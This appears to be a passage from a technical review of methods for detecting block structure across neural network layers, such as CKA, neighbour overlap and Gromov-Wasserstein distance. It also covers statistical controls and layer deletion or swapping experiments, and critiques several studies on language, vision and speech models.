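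Combining the signals can make the disagreement worse. For the first boundary in Llama-3-70B, the separate signals give layers 3, 3 and 4, but the combined method gives layer 28. This can happen because a combined score can peak at a layer where none of the individual signals peaks. For example, if all three signals score 0.9 at layer 28, their total is 2.7. Layer 3 would have a lower total even if two signals scored 1.0 there, as long as the third scored below 0.7. The combined method would then give layer 28 even though the separate signals nearly agree on a boundary around layer 3.

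For two boundaries, the estimate from the full data lies outside its bootstrap interval. This can happen when a small change in the scores makes the method jump from one peak to another, when the resampled data differ systematically from the original, or when the bootstrap does not repeat the original procedure exactly. In each case, the interval is not a reliable guide to the error in the estimate.

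Zhang, Dong and Xu also compared their boundaries with randomly placed ones, using 20 random trials per model. All eight tests gave p = 1.00, so none supports the claimed boundaries.

These results are also odd if the claimed boundaries are no better than random ones, because the p-values should then be spread between 0 and 1. In a one-sided test with 20 random trials, p = 1.00 would normally mean that the claimed boundary came last out of 21. The chance of that is 1 in 21 for one model and about 1 in 38 billion for all eight, if the models are independent.

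The claimed boundaries could be worse than random, or the calculation could contain an error. A correction for multiple tests could also have raised moderate p-values to the maximum of 1. Counting in the wrong direction cannot fully explain the results, because no single one-sided count gives p = 1.00 for both Qwen1.5-14B and Llama-2-13B. The tests therefore do not clearly refute the boundaries either.

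### Diffuse transitions

Zhang, Dong and Xu reply that the transitions between levels are spread over many layers. This is a reasonable explanation for wide bootstrap intervals. If a network changes from one kind of processing to another between layers 20 and 40, small differences in the data could put the estimated boundary anywhere in that range. The signals could also disagree because attention changes earlier than the information that probes recover.

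If this reply is right, the three levels could still usefully describe early, middle and late processing, but there would no longer be a specific point where one block ends and the next begins. Someone who wanted to freeze or prune a whole block would not know which layers to include.

Wide intervals do not show that a diffuse transition exists, because a network that changes at a constant rate would also produce them. Evidence for a diffuse transition would be faster change within a limited range of layers than on either side. An interval covering three quarters of the network is too wide to identify such a range.

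The reply also does not explain the other problems. A diffuse transition should widen an interval, so the estimate from the full data should be more likely to fall inside it. In Llama-3-70B, the signals agree to within one layer, but the combined estimate is far from them.

### Twenty random trials

The second reply is that 20 random trials are too few to detect a difference. This could be true for models whose claimed boundaries have only a small advantage. Zhang, Dong and Xu calculate that 14 trials are enough to detect a difference of 1.68 standard deviations. The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 160, and a test with 20 could easily miss it.

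The reply does not cover Qwen1.5-14B, where the authors' own calculation implies that 20 trials are enough. Twenty trials can also give a significant result in principle, since p would be 1/21, or 0.048, if a claimed boundary did better than all 20 random ones.

More trials are also unlikely to make a p-value of 1.00 significant. If it means that all 20 random boundaries did at least as well as the claimed one, then, with 95% confidence, more than 86% of all random boundaries would too. More trials would measure that percentage more precisely, but p would almost certainly stay far above 0.05. If the 1.00 instead comes from a calculation error, the test needs correcting before more trials can help.

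## Blocks found with CKA, neighbour overlap and Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), mutual kNN overlap and Gromov-Wasserstein distance can find blocks without estimating a probability density. They measure how similar or far apart the texts are within each layer, then compare that pattern between layers. They avoid the ceiling of the KSG estimator, but extreme inputs, dominant coordinates and gradual change can still produce blocks, and the three measures do not always agree on the same network.

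### Centered kernel alignment

Linear CKA measures how far two layers agree on which texts are similar. Let X hold one layer's states, with one row per text and the average state subtracted, and let Y hold the other layer's states for the same texts. Then:

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate or shift one layer's states, or multiply them all by the same number, so steady growth of the residual stream does not affect it. It changes if we stretch one direction more than the others, or shuffle the texts for only one layer.

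In an invented example, four texts have three features, *u*, *v* and *w*. Each feature is +1 for two texts and −1 for the other two, and no two features are correlated.

| Layer A | Layer B | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| u, v | u and v, rotated or doubled | 1.00 |
| u, v | u only | 0.71 |
| u, v | 10u, v | 0.71 |
| u, v | u, w | 0.50 |
| 10u, v | 10u, w | 0.9999 |

Stretching *u* in layer B loses no information, but it lowers CKA as much as deleting *v* does. In the last row, the layers share only one of their two features, yet CKA is almost 1 because that feature is large in both.

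Writing CKA in terms of principal components explains this. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variation along the components of the two layers, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i of one and component j of the other, then:

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

A component with 100 times the variance of another in both layers has 10,000 times the weight in CKA. When each layer has one dominant component, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two components, and the other components have almost no effect.

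Kernel CKA replaces the dot products between states with another similarity score. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ is often the median distance between states. Two texts whose states are the median distance apart then have a similarity of 0.61, and two texts ten times further apart have a similarity of almost zero. This limits the effect of one very distant text, but a group of distant texts that lie close together still stands out.

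### Debiased CKA

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few texts, because part of the score comes from comparing each text with itself, which gives a large value at every layer. For two unrelated Gaussian layers with p dimensions and N texts, CKA averages about p/(N + p). With 768 dimensions, that is 0.75 for 256 texts and 0.04 for 20,000.

This bias can make unrelated layers look like a block. Suppose all 12 layers of a network are unrelated, but the first six spread their variance evenly over 768 directions and the last six over 50. With 256 texts, CKA would average about 0.75 among the first six layers, 0.16 among the last six, and 0.35 between the two groups, so the first six would look like a block.

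Debiased CKA leaves out the comparisons of texts with themselves. Let K and L be the tables of dot products between all pairs of texts at the two layers, with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected measure of agreement is:

HSIC(K,L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

Debiased CKA is HSIC(K,L) divided by √(HSIC(K,K) · HSIC(L,L)). For unrelated layers, the numerator is zero on average, however many texts are used. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses this property to average HSIC over batches of 256 images, which avoids holding the activations for a whole dataset in memory.

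Debiasing CKA corrects for a small sample but doesn't remove the effect of a dominant component. The layers in the last row of the table above would still score close to 1 with any number of texts. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used debiased CKA and found large blocks that depended on a few images.

### Blocks driven by a few images

That study used ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the deepest and widest networks had a long run of layers with very high CKA between them, mostly in the last two of their three stages. Smaller networks also developed a block when they had less training data.

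The layers inside the block shared one principal component, which explained most of their variance. Removing this component before computing CKA nearly eliminated the block. In networks without a block, the first principal component explained much less of the variance.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained each design from ten random seeds. The block appeared in every run of the deep and wide networks that they compared, but its size and exact position varied. Layers inside one run's block were very unlike those inside another's, while layers outside the blocks were somewhat similar across runs.

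In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked for the source of the dominant component by measuring how far each image lay along it. Most images had small values, but some, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one run of a 164-layer ResNet, the dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect on it.

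When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Cosine and RBF kernels gave fainter blocks than the linear kernel, and removing the dominant images eliminated these too.

The layers in these blocks did share a large component, so the blocks were not estimation errors. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers also improved little inside a block, which suggests that those layers added little useful information for the task. But no block was visible without the dominant images, so the block cannot represent a stage of processing that occurs for all inputs. In another experiment, the researchers penalised any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy, so the networks did not need them.

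### The same problem in language models

Nguyen and colleagues tested image networks and left language models for future research. The same effect is worth checking for in language models, because massive activations also give a few inputs very large states that persist across many layers.

A few tokens can account for almost all of the CKA between two layers. In an invented example, one coordinate at both layers is 100 for ten of 1,000 tokens and 0 for the rest. The other 767 coordinates have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the layers. Debiased CKA is about 0.92, and it falls to about zero without the ten tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations could similarly make layers 2 to 30 appear as one block in a CKA matrix. Computing the matrix with and without those tokens would test this. Removing the first principal component is a useful second test, because a dominant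 coordinate can also vary across all tokens instead of only a few.

### Three phases in the CAST study

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *CAST* that CKA with an RBF kernel divides a transformer into three phases: feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They studied GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on Wikipedia text, but they don't say in the main text which model the CKA matrix comes from or at which layers the phases meet. According to the figure caption, CKA between neighbouring layers peaks at the phase boundaries, although similarity should drop there.

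Fu and colleagues also fitted, for each layer, the matrix that best predicts the next layer's states from the current ones, using all the tokens of 2,000 sequences. They define the matrix's effective rank as the number of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each direction, that exceed a threshold. In GPT-2, the effective rank is 683, 740 and 728 for the first three layers, drops to 323 at the next, and then rises at every layer until it reaches 756. The only abrupt change is at 2→3, and the recovery after it is gradual, so these numbers do not show where compression would end and specialisation begin.

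The abrupt change coincides with one of Zhang and Dong's boundaries and with the transition where three coordinates start to dominate Euclidean distances in GPT-2. Massive activations could explain all three. Fu and colleagues fit their matrices with a pseudoinverse, and pseudoinverse software often ignores directions in which the input varies by less than a small fraction of the largest variation. If one direction suddenly becomes much larger, many others fall below that cut-off and the rank drops. As the ordinary directions grow with depth, more of them rise above the cut-off again. Repeating the fit without the first token of each sequence would show whether massive activations are the cause.

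Some of the other evidence is also weak. When Fu and colleagues repeated the fit with features that approximate an RBF kernel, the effective rank stayed high at every depth, so the compression phase appears only in the linear analysis. The roles in their GPT-2 table, such as syntax analysis and semantic core, come from earlier research. They also report the error of each linear fit as a share of the output. This share cannot exceed 1 for a least-squares fit to centred states, but the GPT-2 values range from 8.9 to 38.4, so they must measure something else and cannot support the claim that the linear part of each layer dominates.

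### Mutual kNN overlap

Mutual kNN overlap measures how often two layers give a text the same nearest neighbours. For text *i*, let Aᵢ be the set of its *k* nearest texts at one layer and Bᵢ the set at the other. The score is the average share that the sets have in common:

overlap = (1/kN) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ|

Neighbour overlap, also called mutual kNN, is a fraction between 0 and 1 and involves no density or entropy. Despite the similar name, it is different from kNN mutual information, which is measured in nats.

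The five texts from the KSG example show how it works with k = 1.

| Text | Nearest at first layer | Nearest at second layer | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Yes |
| B | A | C | No |
| C | B | B | Yes |
| D | C | E | No |
| E | D | D | Yes |

The overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. If the layers were unrelated, it would average k/(N − 1), which is 0.25 here.

The overlap score depends only on each text's list of neighbours, so rotating or rescaling all of a layer's states does not change it. If a layer moves two groups of texts far apart without changing any text's neighbours, the overlap is still 1.

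Every text counts equally in the neighbour overlap, so a few extreme ones have little influence. In the example with ten dominant tokens among 1,000, the overlap for k = 10 is about 0.02, while the CKA is 0.92. However, a coordinate that varies strongly across all the texts can determine the neighbours of every text at every layer where it dominates.

### Two blocks in speech models

*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared both measures with cosine similarity on 12- and 24-layer versions of wav2vec2 and wavLM, two families of speech transformers. Each model had been fine-tuned to recognise 35 spoken words from one-second recordings.

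All four models had two blocks. The earlier block covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the later one usually covered the last four or five. CKA and neighbour overlap with k = 8 showed the blocks more clearly than cosine similarity did, and neighbour overlap also showed finer structure inside them.

Cosine similarity compares the two layers coordinate by coordinate, so it is unaffected by rotation only if both layers rotate in the same way, although Dorszewski and colleagues list it as unaffected by rotation. If a layer rotates its input by 90 degrees, cosine similarity can fall to zero, while CKA and neighbour overlap stay at 1. Part of the difference between the measures may therefore come from changes of direction that do not affect which recordings are similar.

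The agreement between CKA and neighbour overlap makes it less likely that a few extreme recordings created the blocks, but it does not rule out a gradual change that speeds up near the end of the network. Dorszewski and colleagues examined only fine-tuned models, so the late block may not have existed before the models learned to separate the 35 words.

The neighbours came from one batch of recordings, so interpreting the scores requires knowing the batch size. With eight neighbours, chance alone would give unrelated layers an overlap of 13% in a batch of 64 but only 0.8% in a batch of 1,024.

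### Neighbours across 24 language models

Neighbour overlap can also compare layers of different models, because it only requires running the same texts through each model. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, kept the last token's state after every layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. Unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of these neighbours.

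A text about ice climbing illustrates the results. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

The pattern held for all pairs of models. Overlap was highest between layers at similar relative depths, which puts a diagonal band in the matrix that compares the two models. Wolfram and Schein tested the band in each of the 276 pairs in four steps:

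1. Average the overlap near the diagonal and subtract the average elsewhere.
2. Cut the matrix into overlapping 5 × 5 tiles and build a new matrix from randomly chosen tiles. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring layers but scrambles the large-scale pattern.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. Count how often a scrambled matrix has a difference at least as large as the real one.

The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 tiles. The band also appeared with other values of *k*, including 1.

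This is strong evidence that changes with depth are not accidents of one model's training, but weaker evidence about blocks, because the test cannot distinguish two networks that change steadily from two with matching blocks. Both pairs would produce a diagonal band, although matching blocks would make it look more like a row of squares. Wolfram and Schein describe a progression and do not propose boundaries. One comparison, between Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, does suggest uneven change. The first 15 to 20 layers match almost one to one, many middle layers of Llama match only a few in Mistral, and the late layers are all relatively similar.

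The pattern also depends on the texts. Many neighbours of the ice-climbing text at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so those layers may have grouped texts by their endings. On random strings of 100 characters, the diagonal band disappeared. Early and late layers looked alike because both grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers did not match between models.

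The original and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at every depth on web text, but their neighbours in the late layers differed much more on prompts that test instruction-following. Finding a late block could therefore depend on whether the input texts resemble the fine-tuning data.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the shapes of two layers' clouds of states. It uses only the distances between texts within each layer, so the layers can have different numbers of coordinates. Let D(i,k) be the distance between texts *i* and *k* at one layer, and E(j,l) the distance between texts *j* and *l* at the other. The measure is:

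GW = min Σ [D(i,k) − E(j,l)]² π(i,j) π(k,l)

The matching π is the amount of text *i*'s weight at the first layer that is assigned to text *j* at the second. Every text has the same total weight, and the algorithm searches for the matching that gives the smallest sum. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a layer does not change the distance, but rescaling it does.

Suppose that at one layer, the distance between texts A and B is 1, between B and C is 2, and between A and C is 3. At the next layer, these distances are 2, 3 and 1. Matching A with C, B with A, and C with B makes all the distances agree, so GW is zero, yet the nearest neighbour has changed for two of the three texts. If the next layer instead doubles every distance, GW is 3.1, even though the layers hold the same information.

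Shuffling the texts of one layer leaves GW unchanged, so it resembles a KL divergence between pooled states more than it resembles CKA. In Gao and colleagues' example with 16 reviews, the best matching between layers of BERT usually paired a review with a different one. They argue that GW can account for changes in each text's neighbours, but it does so only if those changes also alter the overall shape of the point cloud.

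### Networks with known sub-functions

Gao and colleagues, who work at IBM, first tested GW on networks that they had trained to do arithmetic in three steps. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and computes:

- c₁ = (a + b) mod 59
- c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31
- c = (c₂ + b) mod 17

In one version, they trained a three-layer transformer one layer at a time, so that the output of layer 1 had to contain c₁ and the output of layer 2 had to contain c₂. They recorded 31 intermediate results per layer, 93 in all, including those inside each attention head. The output of layer 1 was the closest match to c₁, with a GW distance of 0.02, and the output of layer 2 was the closest match to c₂, with 0.03. Nine results tied for closest to the final answer, at about 0.04. They could therefore use GW distance to locate a known function when they had the correct values for comparison.

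Finding the functions without those values is harder, and this is the problem that matters for block detection. Gao and colleagues identified three main groups in the matrix of all 93 results and noted that this equals the number of functions, but the groups do not line up with the functions. The true boundaries lie near results 31 and 62, and both fall inside a single group, which covers results 20 to 44 and 52 to 72. Another group covers results 12 to 19 and 45 to 51, roughly where the attention scores of the first two layers are. The groups seem to separate kinds of computation within a layer, not the three steps of arithmetic.

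They also trained a version of the network on the whole task at once. Linear probes could not recover c₁ or c₂ exactly anywhere in this network, but a small non-linear probe recovered both from the output of layer 1. They had not fixed where this network should compute each step, so it has no true boundaries to check against.

### BERT before and after fine-tuning

The GW matrix showed no major differences between the layers of pre-trained 12-layer BERT. After fine-tuning on Yelp reviews, the first large change came at layer 9, and layers 10 to 12 looked like a distinct group. Clustering then gave the division into layers 1–8 and 9–12 described at the start. The distribution of distances between reviews also changed at layer 9. The KL divergence between the distance histograms of neighbouring layers was at most 0.11 in the pre-trained model, but 1.58 at layer 9 of the fine-tuned model.

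The position of the boundary depended on the task and the length of training. With SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the first large change came at layers 10 and 11, and layer 12 formed its own block. During fine-tuning on Yelp, only the last layer differed after 300 steps, and layers 9 to 11 began to differ at around 3,000 to 15,000 steps. The changed region seems to have grown backwards from the output, so stopping training earlier could have put the boundary later in the network.

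Three runs on Yelp with different random seeds gave much the same blocks. All three runs probably started from the same pre-trained weights, which would make this a weaker test than the one for image networks.

Gao and colleagues also froze the early layers and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy was 97.47% when they trained layers 8 to 12, 97.43% for layers 9 to 12, 97.19% for layers 10 to 12, 96.7% for layers 11 and 12, and 93.11% for layer 12 alone. These results support the advice to freeze the first eight layers. But accuracy drops by more with each additional frozen layer, and by far the largest drop occurs when layer 11 is frozen, not at the claimed boundary.

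### Number and position of blocks

The table compares these results with the blocks that Zhang and Dong reported for the 12-layer models.

| Network | Measure | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Speech models, fine-tuned | CKA and neighbour overlap | Two blocks, the later one covering the last 4 or 5 layers |
| BERT, pre-trained | GW | No major differences |
| BERT, fine-tuned on Yelp | GW | 1–8, 9–12 |
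| BERT, fine-tuned on Yelp | CKA | Similar blocks, with more variation inside them |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST2 | GW | Two or three groups, with layer 12 alone |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST2 | CKA | Blocks, with a larger late block than GW gives |
| BERT | Zhang and Dong's combined score | 0–4, 5–8, 9–12 |
| GPT-2 | Zhang and Dong's combined score | 0–2, 3–8, 9–12 |
| Model not named in the CAST text | CKA with an RBF kernel | Three blocks, no layer numbers |
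| 24 language models | Neighbour overlap between models | Diagonal band, no blocks proposed |

The reported number of blocks varies. The most common boundary is roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In the speech models and in BERT on Yelp, this boundary may come from fine-tuning, since these models were trained to classify their inputs and their last layers probably changed most.

The match at 8→9 in BERT is limited evidence, because a single boundary placed at random among 11 transitions would hit one of Zhang and Dong's two boundaries 18% of the time. If they used pre-trained BERT, the results also conflict, because GW distance showed no major change there before fine-tuning.

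Measures can disagree even on the same activations. In ResNet9, a small image network, GW showed three or four groups, while CKA and RSM showed gradual change. RSM compares the same distances as GW but always matches each image with itself, so the groups appeared only when the algorithm could match an image with a different one. Gao and colleagues prefer GW partly because its divisions are clearer, but that is an advantage only if the network really has those divisions.

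### When agreement is independent evidence

If two measures find the same block, an artefact that would affect only one of them is a less likely explanation. The table shows which artefacts could create a false block in each measure.

| Possible cause | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap | GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven growth of all states | No | No | Yes |
| A few inputs with huge states | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
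| One coordinate that dominates for all inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too few texts | Yes, unless debiased | Mainly adds noise | Yes |
| Gradual change with depth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When CKA and neighbour overlap find the same blocks, as in the speech models, it is less likely that a few extreme inputs caused them. Agreement between linear and RBF CKA is much weaker evidence, because dominant images produced blocks with both. If CKA and Gromov-Wasserstein distance agree, uneven growth is an unlikely explanation, but a few huge states could still have produced both results.

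Even together, the three measures can't rule out gradual change or a coordinate that dominates everywhere. They also use the same texts and tokens, so an unusual corpus can distort all three results. Researchers can address these problems by comparing pairs of layers that are the same number of layers apart, removing dominant coordinates, and repeating the analysis on a different kind of text.

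## Controls and interventions that test a boundary

Statistical controls can show whether a boundary depends on the estimator, the texts or a few extreme activations. To test whether the network works differently on either side of the boundary, researchers have to alter the network, for example by deleting or swapping layers. Such experiments clearly separate the first and last few layers of many transformers from the rest, but they give much weaker support for boundaries in the middle.

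### Six statistical controls

The table orders the controls from least to most compute required. Most need only synthetic data or stored activations, but repeating the analysis on other training seeds may require retraining the whole network.

| Control | Artefact it can detect | Result that counts against the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known MI | Ceiling and bias of the estimator | Datasets with equal MI differ by as much as the drop at the boundary |
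| Different *k*, number of texts, PCA dimensions and tokens | Dependence on arbitrary settings | The boundary moves or disappears under other reasonable settings |
| Resampling whole documents | Sampling noise and overlapping texts | The boundary lands in many different places |
| Removing outlier coordinates and inputs | Massive activations and dominant datapoints | The boundary disappears |
| Untrained network | Effects of the architecture, the texts or the software | The same boundary appears |
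| Other training seeds | Accidents of one training run | Each run has its boundary in a different place |

To calibrate the estimator, a researcher generates pairs of vectors with a known MI, using the same number of samples and dimensions as the real analysis. For 50-dimensional Gaussian vectors, a correlation of 0.28 in every coordinate gives an MI of about 2 nats, 0.57 gives about 10, and 0.89 gives about 40. Plotting the estimates against these true values shows where they level off near the estimator's ceiling.

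The estimate may also depend on how the mutual information (MI) is spread over the coordinates. A correlation of 0.43 in all 50 coordinates gives about 5 nats, and so does a correlation of 0.99998 in just one. A kNN estimator will probably miss most of the MI in the second case, because that one coordinate supplies only a fiftieth of the average squared distance. Information could therefore appear to be lost between two layers when it has only moved to different coordinates.

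A researcher can test whether the method detects boundaries by planting one. In a 32-layer model, they could leave the states unchanged through layer 16, then from layer 17 on replace ten of each text's 50 PCA components with those of another text, using the same partner at every layer. The later layers would still resemble each other but would share less with the earlier ones. If the method misses this change, its failure to find a boundary in the real network is weak evidence that none exists.

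Settings can also interact, so varying them together is safer than varying them one at a time. Testing every combination of two options each for *k*, the number of texts, the number of components and the choice of tokens takes 16 analyses. A boundary that appears only in last-token states may be real, but the claim should be limited to that token.

The researcher can resample by repeatedly drawing half of the documents without replacement, which avoids the duplicates that distort kNN estimates. Halving the sample lowers the KSG ceiling by about 0.7 nats, so these runs should be compared with each other and not with the full analysis.

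### Untrained networks and other training runs

An untrained network can serve as a control because it has the same layers, residual connections and final normalisation as the trained one, but random weights. A boundary that appears in both is unlikely to mark a learned stage of processing. This control cannot rule out boundaries caused by massive activations, because those activations develop during training.

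Jacobs and colleagues built simplified networks that repeat one layer for each block, and these reproduced the hidden states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Being able to compress a network in this way is therefore not evidence that it has learned separate stages. They also found that stochastic depth, a training method that randomly drops layers, made layers more similar and easier to compress, so the training method can change the apparent blocks.

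Retraining a network with a different seed, which changes its initial weights, shows whether a boundary recurs. If the boundary moves between runs, as the blocks did in Nguyen and colleagues' image networks, it may still be real in each network, but researchers can't attribute its position to the architecture or the training data.

Comparing fine-tuned versions of a model takes less compute than training it again from new seeds, but it is a weaker test. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model and versions trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. The same layers mattered most for mathematics in every version of each model. However, the four versions of each model share most of their training, so they don't confirm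 the result independently.

### Why a statistical boundary need not be functional

The amount a layer changes the hidden state doesn't reliably show how much it affects the output. Suppose a state has length 10, and a layer adds 0.1 in a perpendicular direction. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.99995, but if a later layer multiplies the component in that direction by 1,000, the small addition can determine the answer. Another layer might add a perpendicular update of length 10 in a direction that no later step uses. The cosine similarity is then 0.71, but if we ignore normalisation, deleting the update has no effect on the output.

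Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct inputs, they can construct a transformer that answers every one correctly, but gets every one wrong when the layer that changes its input least is removed. They can make that layer's change as small as they like. Like the example, the proof uses a small change that later layers amplify and large changes that don't affect the answer. It doesn't show that such networks are common.

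They then deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, excluding the first two and last two layers of each model, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between how much a layer changed its input, measured by cosine similarity, and how much accuracy changed without that layer was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Even in Pythia, cosine similarity accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the accuracy change.

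Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against cosine similarity than it seems, because an error of one place counts as wrong and random guessing among 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. But Hinostroza and colleagues consider the error substantial in 53.6% of the rankings.

Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes its input, so a similarity matrix would place the states on either side of it in the same block. But deleting the layer lowered performance by 66% on average and reduced accuracy on one set of science questions to chance.

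The effect of deleting a layer also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced performance by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but only about 1% on a programming one. An intervention can therefore support a boundary for one task and not for another.

### How the interventions work

Researchers can alter a network in several ways:

- Deletion skips a layer, so that its input passes unchanged to the next layer. Zero ablation has the same effect by setting the layer's weights to zero, and can also target only its attention or feed-forward sublayer.
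- A swap exchanges the positions of two layers, and each still runs once.
- Replacement runs a copy of one layer in place of another.
- Repetition runs a layer, or a group of layers, more than once.
- Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another, then measures how far the output moves towards that of the first text.
- Joining, or stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, usually through a trained linear map.

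Patching must leave some of the state unchanged. If the researcher copies the states of all tokens after one layer, every later layer computes what it did for the first text, so the output is the same whichever layer the researcher chose. Copying only one token's state, or one sublayer's output, avoids this problem.

Swaps and replacements test different things. Suppose two neighbouring layers add the updates F and G to the state h. The normal output is h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)). Swapping the layers changes it by:

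[F(h + G(h)) − F(h)] − [G(h + F(h)) − G(h)]

Each bracket measures how much one layer's update depends on the other layer having already run. Swapping the layers is therefore harmless if they work independently, even if they do different things. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first changes the output by F(h + F(h)) − G(h + F(h)), which is small only if the two layers produce similar updates.

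If a boundary is functional, swapping two layers across it should harm the network's performance more than swapping two layers within a block. Layers in the same block receive similar states, so each should work better on the other's usual input. The pairs being compared must be equally far apart, because moving a layer further usually gives it input less like what it normally receives. They must also be at similar depths, because changes to the first few layers are harmful wherever the boundaries are.

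### Deleting and swapping single layers

An early experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted a transformer's layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with a million tokens of text, and also swapped neighbouring layers. They report that the altered models kept 72–95% of the original accuracy. Changing the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, but changes to the last layers of GPT-2 did little harm. In the middle layers, swaps did less damage than deletions.

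Lad and colleagues proposed four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, forming predictions, and sharpening them. The damage from deleting and swapping layers supports the first and last stages. The boundary between the two middle stages, about halfway through the network, is supported mainly by other evidence, such as the logit lens and a rise in neurons that promote particular next tokens. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that stages can overlap.

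Swapping only neighbouring layers is a weak test of a boundary because only one of those swaps crosses it. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. For each pair, Garcia replaced each layer in turn with a copy of the other and recorded the larger of the two average KL divergences between the original and altered next-token predictions.

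If the layers are numbered from 0, layers 4 to 8 form ten pairs, and nine of these were among the ten in the whole model for which replacement did the least damage. The damage for those nine ranged only from 0.036 to 0.043 nats, although the layers were between one and three apart. Layers 4 to 8 look like a block of interchangeable layers, but the block has no sharp edge. The damage grew gradually as Garcia extended the group to layers 3 to 12, and replacement between layers 8 and 9 caused less than 0.10 nats of damage, compared with 2.60 between layers 0 and 1.

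Some of these figures conflict. KL divergence can't be negative, so the average of the values in the two directions must be at least half the larger value. For layers 4 and 5, the larger value is 0.036, so the average should be at least 0.018, but the reported average is 0.001. Garcia also reports that every pair involving the last layer exceeds 2.0 nats and that every neighbouring pair except the first is below 0.10, but the last two layers can't satisfy both. The narrow bootstrap intervals apply to the suspiciously small averages, so they don't establish how reliable the main values are.

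Similarity between states, as measured by CKA, was a poor guide to which layers could be deleted from Qwen3-8B. Garcia compared CKA with swaps as ways to choose layers for deletion. Deleting layer 7, which CKA selected, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting layer 17, which swaps selected, raised it by 2.5%. With three deletions, the increases were 24.3% for CKA and 10.2% for swaps.

The most direct support for a boundary comes from the vision model DINOv2. Jacobs and colleagues found that exchanging its layers within a block preserved accuracy, while exchanging them between blocks made the model collapse. This is the predicted pattern, but the distance between the exchanged layers could explain part of it. In their three-block division of the 12 layers, two layers in the same block are 2.4 layers apart on average, compared with 5.5 for two layers in different blocks. Comparing only pairs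 at the same distance would show how much of the contrast comes from the boundaries.

Jacobs and colleagues also slightly changed the hidden states at different depths and measured the effect on the final state. For tokens that represent parts of the image, the effect varied roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests a steady trend with no obvious break between blocks.

### Rearranging and removing whole groups

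Layers can have similar hidden states but still perform different computations. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden states of Llama 2's layers by cosine similarity and found a large middle block. In the 40-layer version, the groups were layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two. The researchers then altered the middle of the 32-layer version without retraining it.

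Skipping some middle layers, reversing their order or shuffling them caused a gradual loss of performance. Replacing them all with copies of the central layer was by far the most harmful change. The middle layers can therefore process each other's outputs but can't replace each other. Changing their order reduced performance most on mathematics and abstract reasoning tasks.

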